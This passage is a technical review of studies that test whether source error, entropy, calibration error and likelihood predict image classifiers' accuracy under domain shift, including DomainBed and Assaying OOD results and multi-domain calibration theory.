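The networks were trained on three DomainBed datasets, with about 6,000 on RotatedMNIST and about 3,000 each on VLCS and PACS. RotatedMNIST consists of handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, and each angle is a domain.

Each combination of dataset and training domains had 100 random settings of the hyperparameters, the quantities a developer fixes before training. The learning rate varied over a hundredfold range for the digits and a roughly thirtyfold range for VLCS and PACS. Batch sizes ran from 8 to 512 for the digits and from 8 to 45 for VLCS and PACS. All the digit networks shared one small convolutional architecture with 386,000 parameters, and all the VLCS and PACS networks were ResNet-50s with about 25 million parameters, pre-trained on ImageNet. Every network trained for 5,000 steps, and the analysis used the networks as they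 were at the last step.

Vedantam and colleagues split each target domain in half, then computed entropy and the other measures on one half and target error on the other. They calculated Spearman's correlation between each measure and target error for each combination of dataset and domain, and averaged the results. A positive correlation means that networks with a lower value of the measure tend to make fewer target errors. They reversed the sign of any measure whose correlation came out negative, which a user without target labels could not do. For the path norm, described below, the resulting direction was the opposite of what is usually assumed.

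### Distance between domains was a poor guide

Their first test was of the classical theory of learning under distribution shift. In its simplest form, the theory bounds the target error of a classifier $h$ by three terms:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{target}}(h)\le \mathrm{err}_{\text{source}}(h)+d_{\mathcal H}+\lambda$$

The distance $d_{\mathcal H}$ depends on how easily a classifier can tell source images from target images using the network's internal features. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined source and target error that a single classifier could reach on those features.

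The bound was loose because of the distance between the domains. $\lambda$ was small, so a single classifier on these features could have worked on both domains. But the features also made source and target images easy to tell apart, so the distance was large even though many networks did well on the target. In two dimensions, for example, if all the target points lie to the right of all the source points, a vertical line separates the domains perfectly, but one horizontal line may still separate the two classes in both.

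The theory was even less useful for ranking. The best version of the bound had a correlation of 0.509 with target error, but it includes $\lambda$, which requires target labels to compute. Without $\lambda$, the correlation fell to 0.152. For the simplest version, it fell from 0.215 to 0.027. A tighter bound did not necessarily rank better. One version was very tight on RotatedMNIST, but its correlation was lower there (0.422) than on VLCS (0.567).

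### Source entropy duplicates source error

Source error, which is simply one minus source accuracy, did far better, with a correlation of 0.712. Source entropy reached 0.598 and target entropy 0.734. To see whether a measure adds anything to source error, Vedantam and colleagues fitted a regression

$$\text{predicted target error}=\alpha\cdot\text{source error}+\beta\cdot\text{measure}$$

on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. In the joint version, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all datasets and domains, as they would be in a general rule. In the per-environment version, the regression can choose new values for each environment. That requires known target errors from the same environment, so the per-environment figures describe how much information a measure holds and not what a user could achieve.

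The table gives Spearman correlations with target error for eight of the measures. The path norm is computed from a network's squared weights, and sharpness measures how sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights. The Jacobian norm measures how much the output changes with small changes in the input. The two MMD measures are distances between the source and target features.

| Measure | Needs target inputs? | Alone | With source error, joint | With source error, per environment |
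|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | no | 0.712 | – | – |
| Source entropy | no | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Path norm | no | 0.390 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| Sharpness | no | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Target entropy | yes | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Jacobian norm | yes | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| MMD, Gaussian | yes | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| MMD, mean and covariance | yes | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |

Source entropy and source error together rank the networks exactly as well as source error alone, probably because the two measures are strongly correlated (0.857 on RotatedMNIST). If source entropy were related to target error only through source error, its correlation with target error should be roughly $0.857\times0.712=0.610$, and the observed value is 0.598. This calculation is rough because it combines a figure for one dataset with averages over three, but it suggests that source entropy adds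 almost nothing beyond source error.

The per-environment result of 0.705 is slightly lower than source error alone. Vedantam and colleagues write that all measures improve in this version, and that none can make the result worse because the regression can always set $\beta$ to zero. Their table contradicts this for source entropy. The option of setting $\beta$ to zero only guarantees that squared error won't increase on the data used for fitting. An unhelpful extra measure can still slightly lower the rank correlation on the remaining data.

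The study computed source entropy on the networks' own training images, not on held-out ones, and that may also matter. Carrell and colleagues claim that a network trained on log loss stays nearly calibrated on its training images. If that holds here, entropy on those images would be close to the training loss, which, like source error, separates networks that learned the task from networks that didn't. Entropy on held-out source images might behave differently, since overconfidence shows up there, but the study did not measure it.

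Of the measures in the table, only those that used target images clearly raised the correlation. None of the others raised it above 0.713.

### Target entropy and the rotated digits

Target entropy did slightly better than source error overall, but the lead came from one dataset.

| | Source error | Target entropy |
|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | 0.744 | 0.853 |
| VLCS | 0.625 | 0.557 |
| PACS | 0.732 | 0.662 |
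| Mean with equal weight for each dataset | 0.700 | 0.691 |
| Overall figure in the study | 0.712 | 0.734 |

Source error was the better predictor when the datasets were weighted equally. Giving RotatedMNIST half the weight, roughly its share of the networks, yields 0.711 and 0.731, close to the overall figures. Source error also predicted better on the two datasets of natural images and artwork, and overall when measured by $R^2$ (0.608 against 0.582).

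Vedantam and colleagues offer an explanation for the result on the digits. The 100 networks trained on rotations of 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees did much better on digits turned by 15 degrees, which are close to the training range, than on upright digits. Each network has only one source error, so source error can't predict any difference between the two targets. Target entropy can predict this difference because the networks were more confident at 15 degrees, where they made fewer mistakes.

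This explanation is sensible, but it is about how one group of networks performs on two targets. Users normally have one target and want to know which network to use on it. The explanation can account for the higher correlation only if Vedantam and colleagues pooled several targets when they computed it, and it is unclear from their description whether they did.

A made-up example shows how much pooling could matter. Networks P and Q are both trained on the four steeper rotations.

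| Network and target | Source error | Target entropy | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| P at 15 degrees | 1% | 0.20 | 4% |
| Q at 15 degrees | 2% | 0.15 | 6% |
| P at 0 degrees | 1% | 0.60 | 20% |
| Q at 0 degrees | 2% | 0.50 | 24% |

Across all four rows, target entropy has a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with target error, compared with 0.45 for source error. But choosing a network by source error gives the better one, P, at both angles, while choosing by target entropy gives Q. Entropy's higher correlation comes entirely from its being higher on upright digits, which are harder.

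Vedantam and colleagues don't report how much of the 0.853 arises in this way, but the MMD results suggest that much of it could. The MMD measure based on means and covariances has a correlation of only 0.100 by itself, but reaches 0.808 when combined with source error in the per-environment regressions. We would expect this if source error ranked the networks and the distance between source and target features separated near targets from far ones.

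Other work treats the two tasks separately. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) tests a measure of smoothness rather than entropy, and one of its scores is a rank correlation computed separately for each pair of training and target domains. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) studies how performance ranks across domains. It covers only two datasets, and it notes that some of their domains are more uniform than others, which may affect the correlations.

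Even without the pooling problem, a developer who must choose a model before any target images exist could not use target entropy, so the relevant result for them is the one for source entropy.

### Calibration error and likelihood are missing

The study did not test calibration, so it is at most indirectly relevant to claims about it. The supplement, *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers (Appendix)*, refers to 40 measures and lists correlations for 39. These do not include ECE or NLL, on either source or target data. Twenty-one of the 39 are versions of the distance between domains, with or without source error added, and the best of these has a correlation of 0.154. The rest are the two entropies, source error, and measures based on weights, gradients, features or smoothness.

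The results for source entropy can't replace the missing results for ECE and NLL because entropy, unlike those measures, can't distinguish an overconfident network from an equally confident accurate one. Other researchers can't simply compute ECE and NLL themselves, because Vedantam and colleagues released one set of network weights rather than all 12,000, citing the difficulty of releasing so many.

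The appendix contains two more results on entropy. A joint regression on source error, both entropies, sharpness and the two MMD measures reached a correlation of 0.804, compared with 0.777 for source error and target entropy alone. The larger regression added sharpness and the MMD measures as well as source entropy, so the gain can't be credited to source entropy. Both regressions also needed target images. The second result comes from 3,000 more networks, trained on VLCS with CORAL, an algorithm that makes the statistics of a network's features similar across the training domains. All but the MMD and Jacobian measures performed about as well as they had with ERM, so the entropy results do not seem to depend on ERM.

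### A wide pool on small datasets

The 12,000 networks cover many training runs but few datasets and architectures. PACS and VLCS are small, and RotatedMNIST applies an artificial shift to a simple task. All the networks trained on a given dataset share one architecture. Vedantam and colleagues expected architecture to matter less than hyperparameters and left it for later work. The correlations are therefore of little use for comparing a ResNet with a vision transformer, since the two may differ in typical confidence for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

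The pool also contains networks that nobody would deploy. Vedantam and colleagues chose the hyperparameter ranges so that the networks would reach different levels of performance, and they trained every network for 5,000 steps whether or not it had learned the task. Any measure that separates failed runs from successful ones will therefore show a decent correlation, but that correlation could be much lower among the successful runs alone. The scatter plots fit this concern, since networks with the same source accuracy still varied considerably in target accuracy.

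Small differences in the results also deserve caution. Target entropy's overall lead over source error is 0.022, and the results table gives no interval for it. The tiny p-values that Vedantam and colleagues mention are for the correlations, not the differences between them. The evidence that source entropy adds nothing to source error is stronger, because adding it did not improve rank correlation in either the joint or the per-environment regression. $R^2$ was less consistent, falling from 0.608 for source error alone to 0.555 in the joint regression but rising to 0.620 in the per-environment one.

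### Later tests, to 2026

As of September 2026, no later study appears to have directly tested source entropy as a signal for ranking networks. Two later studies examine related measures, one using confidence on the target and the other using source ECE and NLL.

*What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) ranked 573 classifiers by their mean confidence on unlabelled target images. Mean confidence is closely related to entropy, since high confidence corresponds to low entropy. The ImageNet comparison combined 173 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet with 89 vision-language models such as CLIP, which can label ImageNet pictures without training on that dataset. The Spearman correlations between mean confidence and target accuracy were as follows.

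| Target | Source accuracy | Mean confidence on target |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.954 | 0.711 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.452 | 0.829 |
| ObjectNet | 0.619 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.983 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.641 | 0.051 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.021 | 0.192 |

Confidence on the target predicted performance on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet better than source accuracy did. This is probably partly because the pool included vision-language models, which did not follow the same line between source and target accuracy as the other networks. Source accuracy was the better predictor when the target was a re-collection of the source data. Confidence was almost useless on noisy CIFAR-10 images, and neither signal helped much on Camelyon17. These results, from far more varied networks, agree with the mixed results that Vedantam and colleagues found for target entropy.

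Tu and colleagues also point to a weakness that entropy shares. A network that assigns every picture to the same class with full confidence has zero entropy and is nearly always wrong. They therefore devised a score that is also higher when a network predicts the classes in realistic proportions, using a separate vision-language model to estimate those proportions. They compared it with a certainty score based on squared probabilities, which tends to rise as entropy falls. On DomainNet, the correlation with performance on the target was 0.412 for certainty and 0.740 for the combined score. On ObjectNet, the correlations were 0.881 and 0.963.

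*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of what the 2021 study lacked. They followed the DomainBed procedure on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita (animals photographed by camera traps), with ERM and four other algorithms. They saved 51 checkpoints from each of 540 training runs and compared rules for choosing one checkpoint per run using only source data. Their version of ECE uses overlapping bins and squared gaps. The table gives the mean target accuracy of the chosen checkpoints, in percent.

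| Dataset | Highest source accuracy | Lowest source ECE | Lowest source NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 60.87 | 2.55 | 60.40 |
| PACS | 80.73 | 73.58 | 80.02 |
| TerraIncognita | 42.74 | 41.41 | 42.78 |

On OfficeHome, choosing by ECE picked the checkpoint from step 0, before any fine-tuning, in 94.4% of the runs. That network spreads its probabilities almost evenly over 65 classes and is right about as often as its low confidence implies. The mean target NLL of the chosen checkpoints was 4.19, close to the $\ln 65=4.17$ of a uniform guess. The theoretical examples describe this kind of calibrated but useless network, and every ordinary training run produces one. Choosing by NLL avoided this problem and came within a point of choosing by source accuracy on all three datasets, but had no meaningful advantage on any of them.

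Picking the checkpoint with the lowest source entropy would probably fail in the opposite direction. It would not choose step 0, because an untrained network has high entropy, but it could favour a late checkpoint that has become overconfident. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

They also tried a more careful rule, which keeps only the checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best source accuracy and then chooses among them by a combination of NLL and ECE computed class by class. They developed the rule on PACS and evaluated it on the 360 runs for the other two datasets. Compared with choosing by source accuracy alone, it raised mean target accuracy by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. Over all 540 runs, 76 lost at least one point. Target NLL and target ECE improved slightly, with intervals that excluded zero. In a separate comparison on the same two datasets,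 temperature scaling removed nearly all of the advantage in ECE. After scaling, ECE multiplied by 100 was 5.00 for source accuracy and 4.99 for the new rule.

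## Thirty-one thousand fine-tuned networks on 172 dataset pairs

Vedantam and colleagues tested source entropy but not ECE or NLL. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, measured both on more than 31,000 image classifiers. They were the first to compare several proposed stand-ins for target accuracy, including calibration and resistance to corrupted images and adversarial attack, under the same conditions on real data. Their results show whether source calibration predicts target accuracy and whether it predicts target calibration.

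### The networks and the shifts

Every network started from one of nine architectures with published weights trained on ImageNet. Three are convolutional (ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 and EfficientNetV2), three are transformers (ViT-B, DeiT and Swin), and three use simpler layers in place of both (gMLP, MLP-Mixer and ResMLP). Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned each architecture on 36 datasets and varied five settings:

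- the training set (all of it, 100 images per class, or 10 images per class)
- the learning rate (0.0005 or 0.00005)
- the length of training (10 or 100 passes over the data)
- the part of the network that training changes (all of it or only the last layer)
- the augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images (standard, RandAugment or AugMix)

This makes 72 combinations for each architecture and dataset, or 23,328 networks. A preliminary sweep probably accounts for most of the rest of the 31,000. The sweep covered learning rates over a thousandfold range and between 3 and 1,000 passes on three datasets, and the four combinations kept from it included the best one for each architecture. The pool should therefore contain fewer failed runs than that of Vedantam and colleagues, who chose their ranges to produce networks of different quality. It still contains weak networks, such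 as those in which only a new last layer was trained, on ten images per class.

The 36 datasets form ten tasks, and the datasets in a task have the same labels. For most tasks, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned on one dataset and used each of the others as a target. For the four WILDS tasks, they used the source and target sets that WILDS provides. This gives 172 source-target pairs. More than half of them, 90, come from SVIRO, a collection of simulated images of the interiors of ten car models.

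They measured classification error, NLL and ECE (with ten bins) for each network. They also measured error under adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to an image to cause a mistake, and "demographic disparity", which compares a network's predictions on two automatically chosen groups of images. They used disparity to check whether a network behaves consistently and warned against treating it as a measure of fairness. They did not measure entropy, so the study cannot confirm or correct the 2021 result for source entropy.

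### From 172 correlations to one score

For each dataset pair, Wenzel and colleagues ranked the networks fine-tuned on the source dataset by a measure computed on that dataset and by error on the target dataset, then computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Each correlation therefore covers a few hundred networks rather than 31,000. It covers 216 if they included only networks trained on a full dataset, and 648 if they also included those trained on 10 or 100 images per class. Their description does not make clear which they did.

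They avoided pooling networks from different dataset pairs, because pooling easy and hard pairs can create a trend that is absent within each pair. Such pooling may have inflated the 2021 study's result for target entropy.

They then averaged the correlations within each task and gave the ten tasks equal weight:

$$\text{score}(A,B)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{i\in T_t}\rho\big(A_{\text{source},i},\,B_{\text{target},i}\big)$$

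Here $A$ is the source measure, $B$ the target measure, $T_t$ the set of dataset pairs in task $t$, and $\rho$ Spearman's correlation. Their printed formula omits the division by ten, although they describe the result as an average. A positive score means that better values of $A$ go with better values of $B$, so a positive score for ECE means that networks with lower ECE tend to make fewer mistakes on the target.

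The weights reduce SVIRO's share of the score from 52% to 10%, but the four WILDS tasks, which have only one dataset pair each, then make up 40%. Changing the correlation for FMoW alone from −0.6 to 0.6 would raise the overall score by 0.12.

As Wenzel and colleagues point out, the average is not a correlation. A score of 1 would mean the measure ranked the networks perfectly on every pair, but the relation between measure and error could still differ from pair to pair. The score also does not show how much the separate correlations vary, which matters a great deal for ECE.

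### Source error, ECE and NLL

Source error scored 0.49, the highest of any source measure. If source and target error on one dataset pair were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.49 would mean that, of two networks, the one with the lower source error also had the lower target error about two thirds of the time. The 2021 study had a higher figure, 0.712, but it used only three datasets and a pool that was meant to contain poor networks.

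Source ECE did not predict target accuracy or target NLL. Better-calibrated networks tended to be more accurate on source data, and source error was related to target error, but these two relationships don't imply that ECE is related to target error. If the correlation on some dataset pair were 0.5 between ECE and source error and 0.49 between source error and target error, the correlation between ECE and target error could be anywhere from −0.51 to almost 1.

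Source NLL was a weaker predictor than source error. This fits the theory, since NLL includes a calibration part and source error does not.

The relation between source and target accuracy depended heavily on the task. Wenzel and colleagues plotted one against the other for networks fine-tuned on a full dataset with all weights updated, and found four patterns. On some dataset pairs, target accuracy rose with source accuracy. On others, the points formed a vertical line (similar source accuracy, very different target accuracy), a horizontal line (poor target accuracy whatever the source accuracy), or a cloud with no trend. They never saw target accuracy fall as source accuracy rose, although Teney and colleagues later found such cases in narrower pools of networks.

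The next table shows these patterns by task. The last column is for the narrower question of whether source error identifies the best of the nine architectures. It gives Spearman correlations calculated from the mean errors that Wenzel and colleagues report for each architecture, after they chose the other settings on held-out source data.

| Task | Dataset pairs | Source and target accuracy across networks | Correlation across nine architectures |
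|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 12 | rising trend or vertical line | 0.33 |
| VLCS | 12 | rising trend or vertical line | 0.73 |
| OfficeHome | 12 | rising trend | 0.97 |
| DomainNet | 30 | rising trend on almost all pairs | 0.83 |
| TerraIncognita | 12 | horizontal line or no trend | 0.75 |
| SVIRO | 90 | vertical line on almost all pairs | 0.85 |
| Camelyon17 | 1 | vertical line | 0.82 |
| FMoW | 1 | rising trend | 0.98 |
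| iWildCam | 1 | rising trend | 0.68 |
| RxRx1 | 1 | rising trend | 1.00 |

The mean of the last column is about 0.80, well above 0.49. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.80 comes from only nine architectures and averaging over the datasets in a task removes much of the noise. Still, source error seems to predict which architecture does well on average better than it predicts which individual network does well on one target.

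The SVIRO result also makes vertical lines harder to interpret. Mean source errors on SVIRO range only from 1.4% to 4.7%, so the points look vertical on a plot, but their order still closely matches the order of target errors. Wenzel and colleagues considered whether vertical lines arise because the source data are too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. They rejected this explanation because the same architectures should then do best everywhere, whereas the order looked largely random across dataset pairs. The order looks less random in their task averages, where DeiT or Swin had the lowest target error on nine of the ten tasks, and DeiT was within 0.3 points of the best on the tenth, VLCS. Harder source test images might therefore reveal differences between networks that near-perfect accuracy hides.

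PACS is the clearest exception. ResNet-50 had a lower source error than gMLP (5.4% versus 7.0%) but a higher target error (49.9% versus 43.4%). A second signal besides source error would be useful here.

### Adjusting for source error

A measure can rank networks well merely because it repeats what source error already shows. To find out what a measure adds, Wenzel and colleagues computed an adjusted predictiveness score. On each dataset pair, they fitted a straight line that predicts a network's target error from its source error and took the residual, the part of target error that the line misses:

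$$r_j=e^{\text{target}}_j-\big(a+b\,e^{\text{source}}_j\big)$$

Here $e_j$ is the error of network $j$, and $a$ and $b$ are the intercept and slope of the line. They then correlated the measure with the residuals and averaged the correlations over dataset pairs as before. In the following made-up example with five networks, the fitted line is $10+2\,e^{\text{source}}$, with errors in percent.

| Network | Source error | Target error | Line's prediction | Residual | Measure U | Measure V |
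|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 33 | 30 | +3 | 20 | 0.09 |
| B | 12 | 30 | 34 | −4 | 25 | 0.02 |
| C | 14 | 37 | 38 | −1 | 29 | 0.04 |
| D | 16 | 44 | 42 | +2 | 35 | 0.08 |
| E | 18 | 46 | 46 | 0 | 40 | 0.05 |

Measure U has a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with target error, but it ranks the networks in the same order as source error does, and its correlation with the residuals is −0.1. Someone who already knew the source errors would therefore learn nothing from it. They would learn a lot from measure V, which has a correlation of only 0.3 with target error but ranks the residuals perfectly.

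Error on corrupted images added almost nothing to source error as a predictor of target error. Wenzel and colleagues applied 17 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the source test images, which a user could do without collecting new data. Error on these images had a score of 0.44 with target error, nearly as good as source error's. After adjustment for source error, the score fell to 0.01, which they attribute to the close relation between source error and corrupted error (average correlation 0.68).

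That explanation is probably right but incomplete. If the three averages were ordinary correlations, the adjusted score would be about

$$\frac{0.44-0.68\times0.49}{\sqrt{1-0.49^2}}\approx0.12.$$

This formula applies to each dataset pair separately, not to averages over pairs. The adjusted score could be below 0.12 if corrupted error follows source error most closely on the pairs where source error predicts target error well.

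Wenzel and colleagues found no sign, on average, that source ECE is like V, which is weak by itself but informative about the residuals. All the secondary measures provided only limited information after adjustment, and source NLL added little or nothing.

The adjustment has two weaknesses. It assumes a straight line, although Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends are curved. On a curved trend the residuals still depend on source error, so a measure that only reflects source error can appear to add predictive information. The adjusted scores are also averages over tasks, so a measure that helps on some tasks and misleads on others can score near zero.

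A network's accuracy on ImageNet before fine-tuning was among the strongest predictors after adjustment. A user could look up that accuracy without any target data. But the study has only nine pre-trained networks, so it has only nine values of ImageNet accuracy. Any other property the better networks share, such as a particular training recipe, could produce the same result. Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet added little to ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

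### Why calibration has a factor of its own

Wenzel and colleagues also used factor analysis, a method that explains many related measurements by a few underlying quantities. They made a table with one row for each network trained on a full dataset, in principle 7,776 of them, and 16 columns for the measures on source, corrupted and target images. Factor analysis approximates each standardized column $c_i$ as a weighted sum of factors $f_1,\dots,f_k$:

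$$c_i\approx\lambda_{i1}f_1+\dots+\lambda_{ik}f_k$$

The weights $\lambda$, called loadings, lie between −1 and 1. Because the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two columns is roughly the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For example, two measures with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor, and zero on the others, would have a correlation of about 0.72. Two measures that depend on different factors would have a correlation near zero.

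Four factors passed the usual threshold. Classification error, NLL and adversarial error shared the first factor on both source and corrupted images, and classification error and NLL on the target also depended heavily on it. The second factor appeared only in the target measures. ECE and demographic disparity each had mostly their own factor.

A second signal is useful only if it differs from source error and is still related to target error. NLL differs little from source error because the two share a factor. ECE has its own factor, so it differs from source error, but it isn't related to target error. The target measures also have a separate factor, so part of what they capture has no counterpart in any of the study's source measures.

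The factor analysis deserves less weight than the correlations because it pools networks from all 36 training datasets. Mean source error ranges from about 2% on SVIRO to more than 90% for most architectures on RxRx1. Wenzel and colleagues mention standardizing the columns but do not say whether they did so separately for each dataset. Unless they did, the first factor partly reflects how hard each dataset is, an effect they avoided when computing the correlations.

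Most NLL values were between 0 and 5, but a few reached 10 billion, because a single confident mistake can increase NLL without limit. The factor analysis therefore used $10(1-e^{-x/10})$ in place of each value $x$, which turns 1 into 0.95 and 5 into 3.9 and never exceeds 10. Rank correlations don't need this transformation, since an extreme value only puts a network in last place.

### Source calibration and target calibration

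Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether ECE on source data shows which networks' confidences to trust on the target. They correlated each measure on source data with the same measure on the target, and found the strongest correlation for adversarial error and the weakest for ECE. They conclude that a network with good source calibration is not necessarily well calibrated elsewhere. They consider this an important practical problem because many systems in use are calibrated only on source data.

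This agrees with the theory that a change in the mix of inputs can break calibration, and with D'Amour and colleagues' example of two networks whose calibration matched only on familiar cameras.

ECE measured on corrupted source images was significantly more informative about target ECE than ECE measured on ordinary source images. ECE was the only measure for which corruption helped in this way, probably because corrupted images expose overconfidence that ordinary ones do not. This helps predict which networks will have trustworthy confidences, but not which will be most accurate.

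### Opposite results on different tasks

The average for source ECE hides large differences between tasks. Better-calibrated networks had clearly higher target accuracy on TerraIncognita but clearly lower target accuracy on FMoW. Choosing the network with the lowest ECE would therefore tend to help on TerraIncognita and hurt on FMoW.

An average correlation near zero can arise in very different ways. If ECE had a correlation of 0 on all ten tasks, it would be useless everywhere but would not systematically mislead anyone. If it had a correlation of 0.6 on five tasks and −0.6 on the other five, the average would also be 0, but ECE would be a strong signal on every task. A user would need target labels to find out whether the correlation was positive or negative, so on a new task the second case is no more helpful than the first and considerably riskier.

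The evidence for the two signs is unequal, because the TerraIncognita result averages 12 dataset pairs and the FMoW result comes from only one. The negative relation on FMoW may well be real, but one pair isn't enough to tell whether it would hold on other satellite images.

On FMoW, one possible cause is that some networks were trained longer and more thoroughly than others. All nine architectures had mean source errors between 47% and 56%. A network trained for 100 passes could become confident about nearly every image while getting about half of them wrong, which would give it a high ECE. A network in which only a new last layer was trained might be less accurate but also less confident, and so better calibrated. The more accurate networks would then have the worse ECE. Wenzel and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Carrell and colleagues' experiments show that the relation between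 ECE and error depends on how far training has gone.

The difficulty of the shift does not seem to explain the signs. Wenzel and colleagues measured difficulty as the share of source accuracy that networks lose on the target:

$$\text{difficulty}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}}$$

For DeiT, this measure of difficulty is 0.61 on TerraIncognita and 0.14 on FMoW, so the two tasks differ widely in difficulty. But across all the tasks, the correlations for ECE, NLL and source error show no clear pattern when plotted against difficulty.

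The positive result for ECE on TerraIncognita is also less encouraging than it looks, because Wenzel and colleagues report that source error was the strongest source predictor on every task, including this one. Source accuracy looks to be of little use in their TerraIncognita plots, but the plots leave out the networks in which only a new last layer was trained. The correlations include those networks, so the wider pool may contain a trend that the plots don't show. Liu and colleagues also used TerraIncognita, and choosing by ECE gave slightly worse target accuracy than choosing by source accuracy. They trained on several domains and compared checkpoints from a single run, so their result doesn't contradict the correlation across runs, but it shows that the correlation is not a safe basis for choosing a checkpoint.

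Results for the other measures also depended on the shift. When networks were trained on sketches, clip art or simulated images and tested on real photographs, the measures computed on corrupted images predicted target accuracy better than when the shift went the other way.

### Error on a third domain

The best predictor of target error was error on additional labelled domains. For example, if a network was trained on OfficeHome's art images and the target was clip art, Wenzel and colleagues averaged its error on the two remaining domains, product shots and real photographs, to predict its error on clip art. This average predicted target error better than source error did, and it added significant information after adjustment for source error. They call this the most reliable selection procedure they considered.

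This makes sense if some networks are more robust to changes in general. Two networks with the same source error may rely to different degrees on details peculiar to the source images, and testing them on any other domain can reveal that difference. The third domain does not have to resemble the target closely, although a closer resemblance should help.

The comparison with source error needs care. The four WILDS tasks have no third domain in this study, so the score for held-out error can cover at most six tasks, while the 0.49 for source error covers ten. Held-out error is also an average over several datasets, as many as eight on SVIRO, which reduces noise. Still, among the measures taken on held-out domains, error was again the strongest predictor. Calibration on those domains was associated with higher target accuracy on some tasks and lower accuracy on others.

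A third labelled domain is also costly, and a developer who has one might get a better network by adding it to the training data. Leaving out each training domain in turn, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe, gives some of the benefit of a third domain using data the developer already has, but requires several training runs for each candidate.

### Random seeds and pre-training

Wenzel and colleagues trained each configuration once because, they state, repeating the runs with different random seeds would have added too much to an already large computation. Their averages cover many runs, usually more than 100, so chance differences between individual networks should largely cancel out.

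But a user may have several copies of one network that differ only in their random seeds, and the study can't show whether the best-calibrated copy would be the most accurate on the target. Another signal could help most here, because source error is of little use in choosing among such copies, as D'Amour and colleagues found with ResNet-50. A study that compares different architectures and training settings could miss a relation that exists only among copies, or find one that doesn't hold among them.

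Architecture is also confounded with pre-training, because the nine networks were pre-trained with different optimizers, schedules, augmentations and sometimes datasets. ViT-B, for example, was first trained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, yet DeiT and Swin had lower mean error on both source and target. Wenzel and colleagues warn that such differences probably affect their comparison of architectures, even though they fine-tuned all the networks the same way. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (2024), a later comparison of pre-trained networks, supports this warning with its finding that large pre-training datasets don't guarantee robustness after fine-tuning.

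Pre-training could affect the results for ECE as well. If makers' pre-training recipes differ in how confident they make networks, ECE will partly reflect which recipe was used, and a recipe may do well or badly on the target for unrelated reasons. Separating the effect of calibration from that of the recipe would require computing correlations within each architecture, but each reported score combines all nine.

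Wenzel and colleagues also appear to have measured ECE right after fine-tuning, without temperature scaling, which could have changed the ranking by ECE. Their result is therefore evidence against using the raw ECE of fine-tuned networks, but some other measure of uncertainty, taken after scaling, might still do better.

### Checking the study since 2022

The released code, *Assaying OOD*, lets other researchers run the same evaluations on their own networks. Its main page has no table of results for the 31,000 networks, which readers would need to recompute the correlations by architecture or length of training. Repeating the whole study took the equivalent of about 17 years on a single Nvidia T4 graphics processor, spread over many machines, although repeating it for one task or architecture would take far less. Ecosyste.ms' *Assaying OOD*, an automatic record of the code repository, lists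 no forks (copies made to build on) and no changes for almost three years. This suggests little reuse, but researchers can download and run the code without making a fork.

The 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues partly check these findings on newer training runs, and their results agree for source ECE and source NLL. But the experiments cover only three datasets and compare checkpoints within each run, so they do not test the large differences between tasks that Wenzel and colleagues found.

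## Calibration checked on several domains at once

Wenzel and colleagues found that, on average, ECE on source data does not predict target accuracy. But a single ECE can hide differences between domains. Suppose a network gives a group of patients at two hospitals a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of them turn out to be ill at one hospital and 95% at the other. With equal numbers from each hospital, the network looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled patients, even though it overestimates the risk at the first hospital and underestimates it at the second. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, treat such a mismatch as a warning that the network relies on something that varies between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays. They argue that a network calibrated at each hospital separately is more likely to work at a new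 one. This is the strongest theoretical case for a link between calibration and target accuracy.

For a label $Y$ that is 0 or 1, a classifier $f$ has multi-domain calibration if, for every training domain $e$ and every score $\alpha$ that $f$ produces there,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha,\;E=e]=\alpha.$$

A weaker requirement is that the left-hand side be the same in every domain, whatever its value. Wald and colleagues call this invariance. They prove that if a classifier is invariant, applying one function to its scores in all domains makes it calibrated in all of them, without increasing its squared error in any. A network that is overconfident to the same degree in every hospital is therefore easy to correct. It is more worrying if the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different hospitals.

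### Why an unstable feature breaks calibration

A small example shows the mechanism. Labels $y$ are $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. One feature is stable, with mean $y$ and variance 1 in every domain. The other is unstable, with variance 1 and a mean of $1.5y$ in domain A but $0.5y$ in domain B. A network computes the score $s=w\cdot x$ and gives the positive label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the score has mean $m_i y$ and variance $v_i$ in domain $i$, Bayes' rule gives

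$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid s)}{P(y=-1\mid s)}=\frac{2m_i}{v_i}\,s.$$

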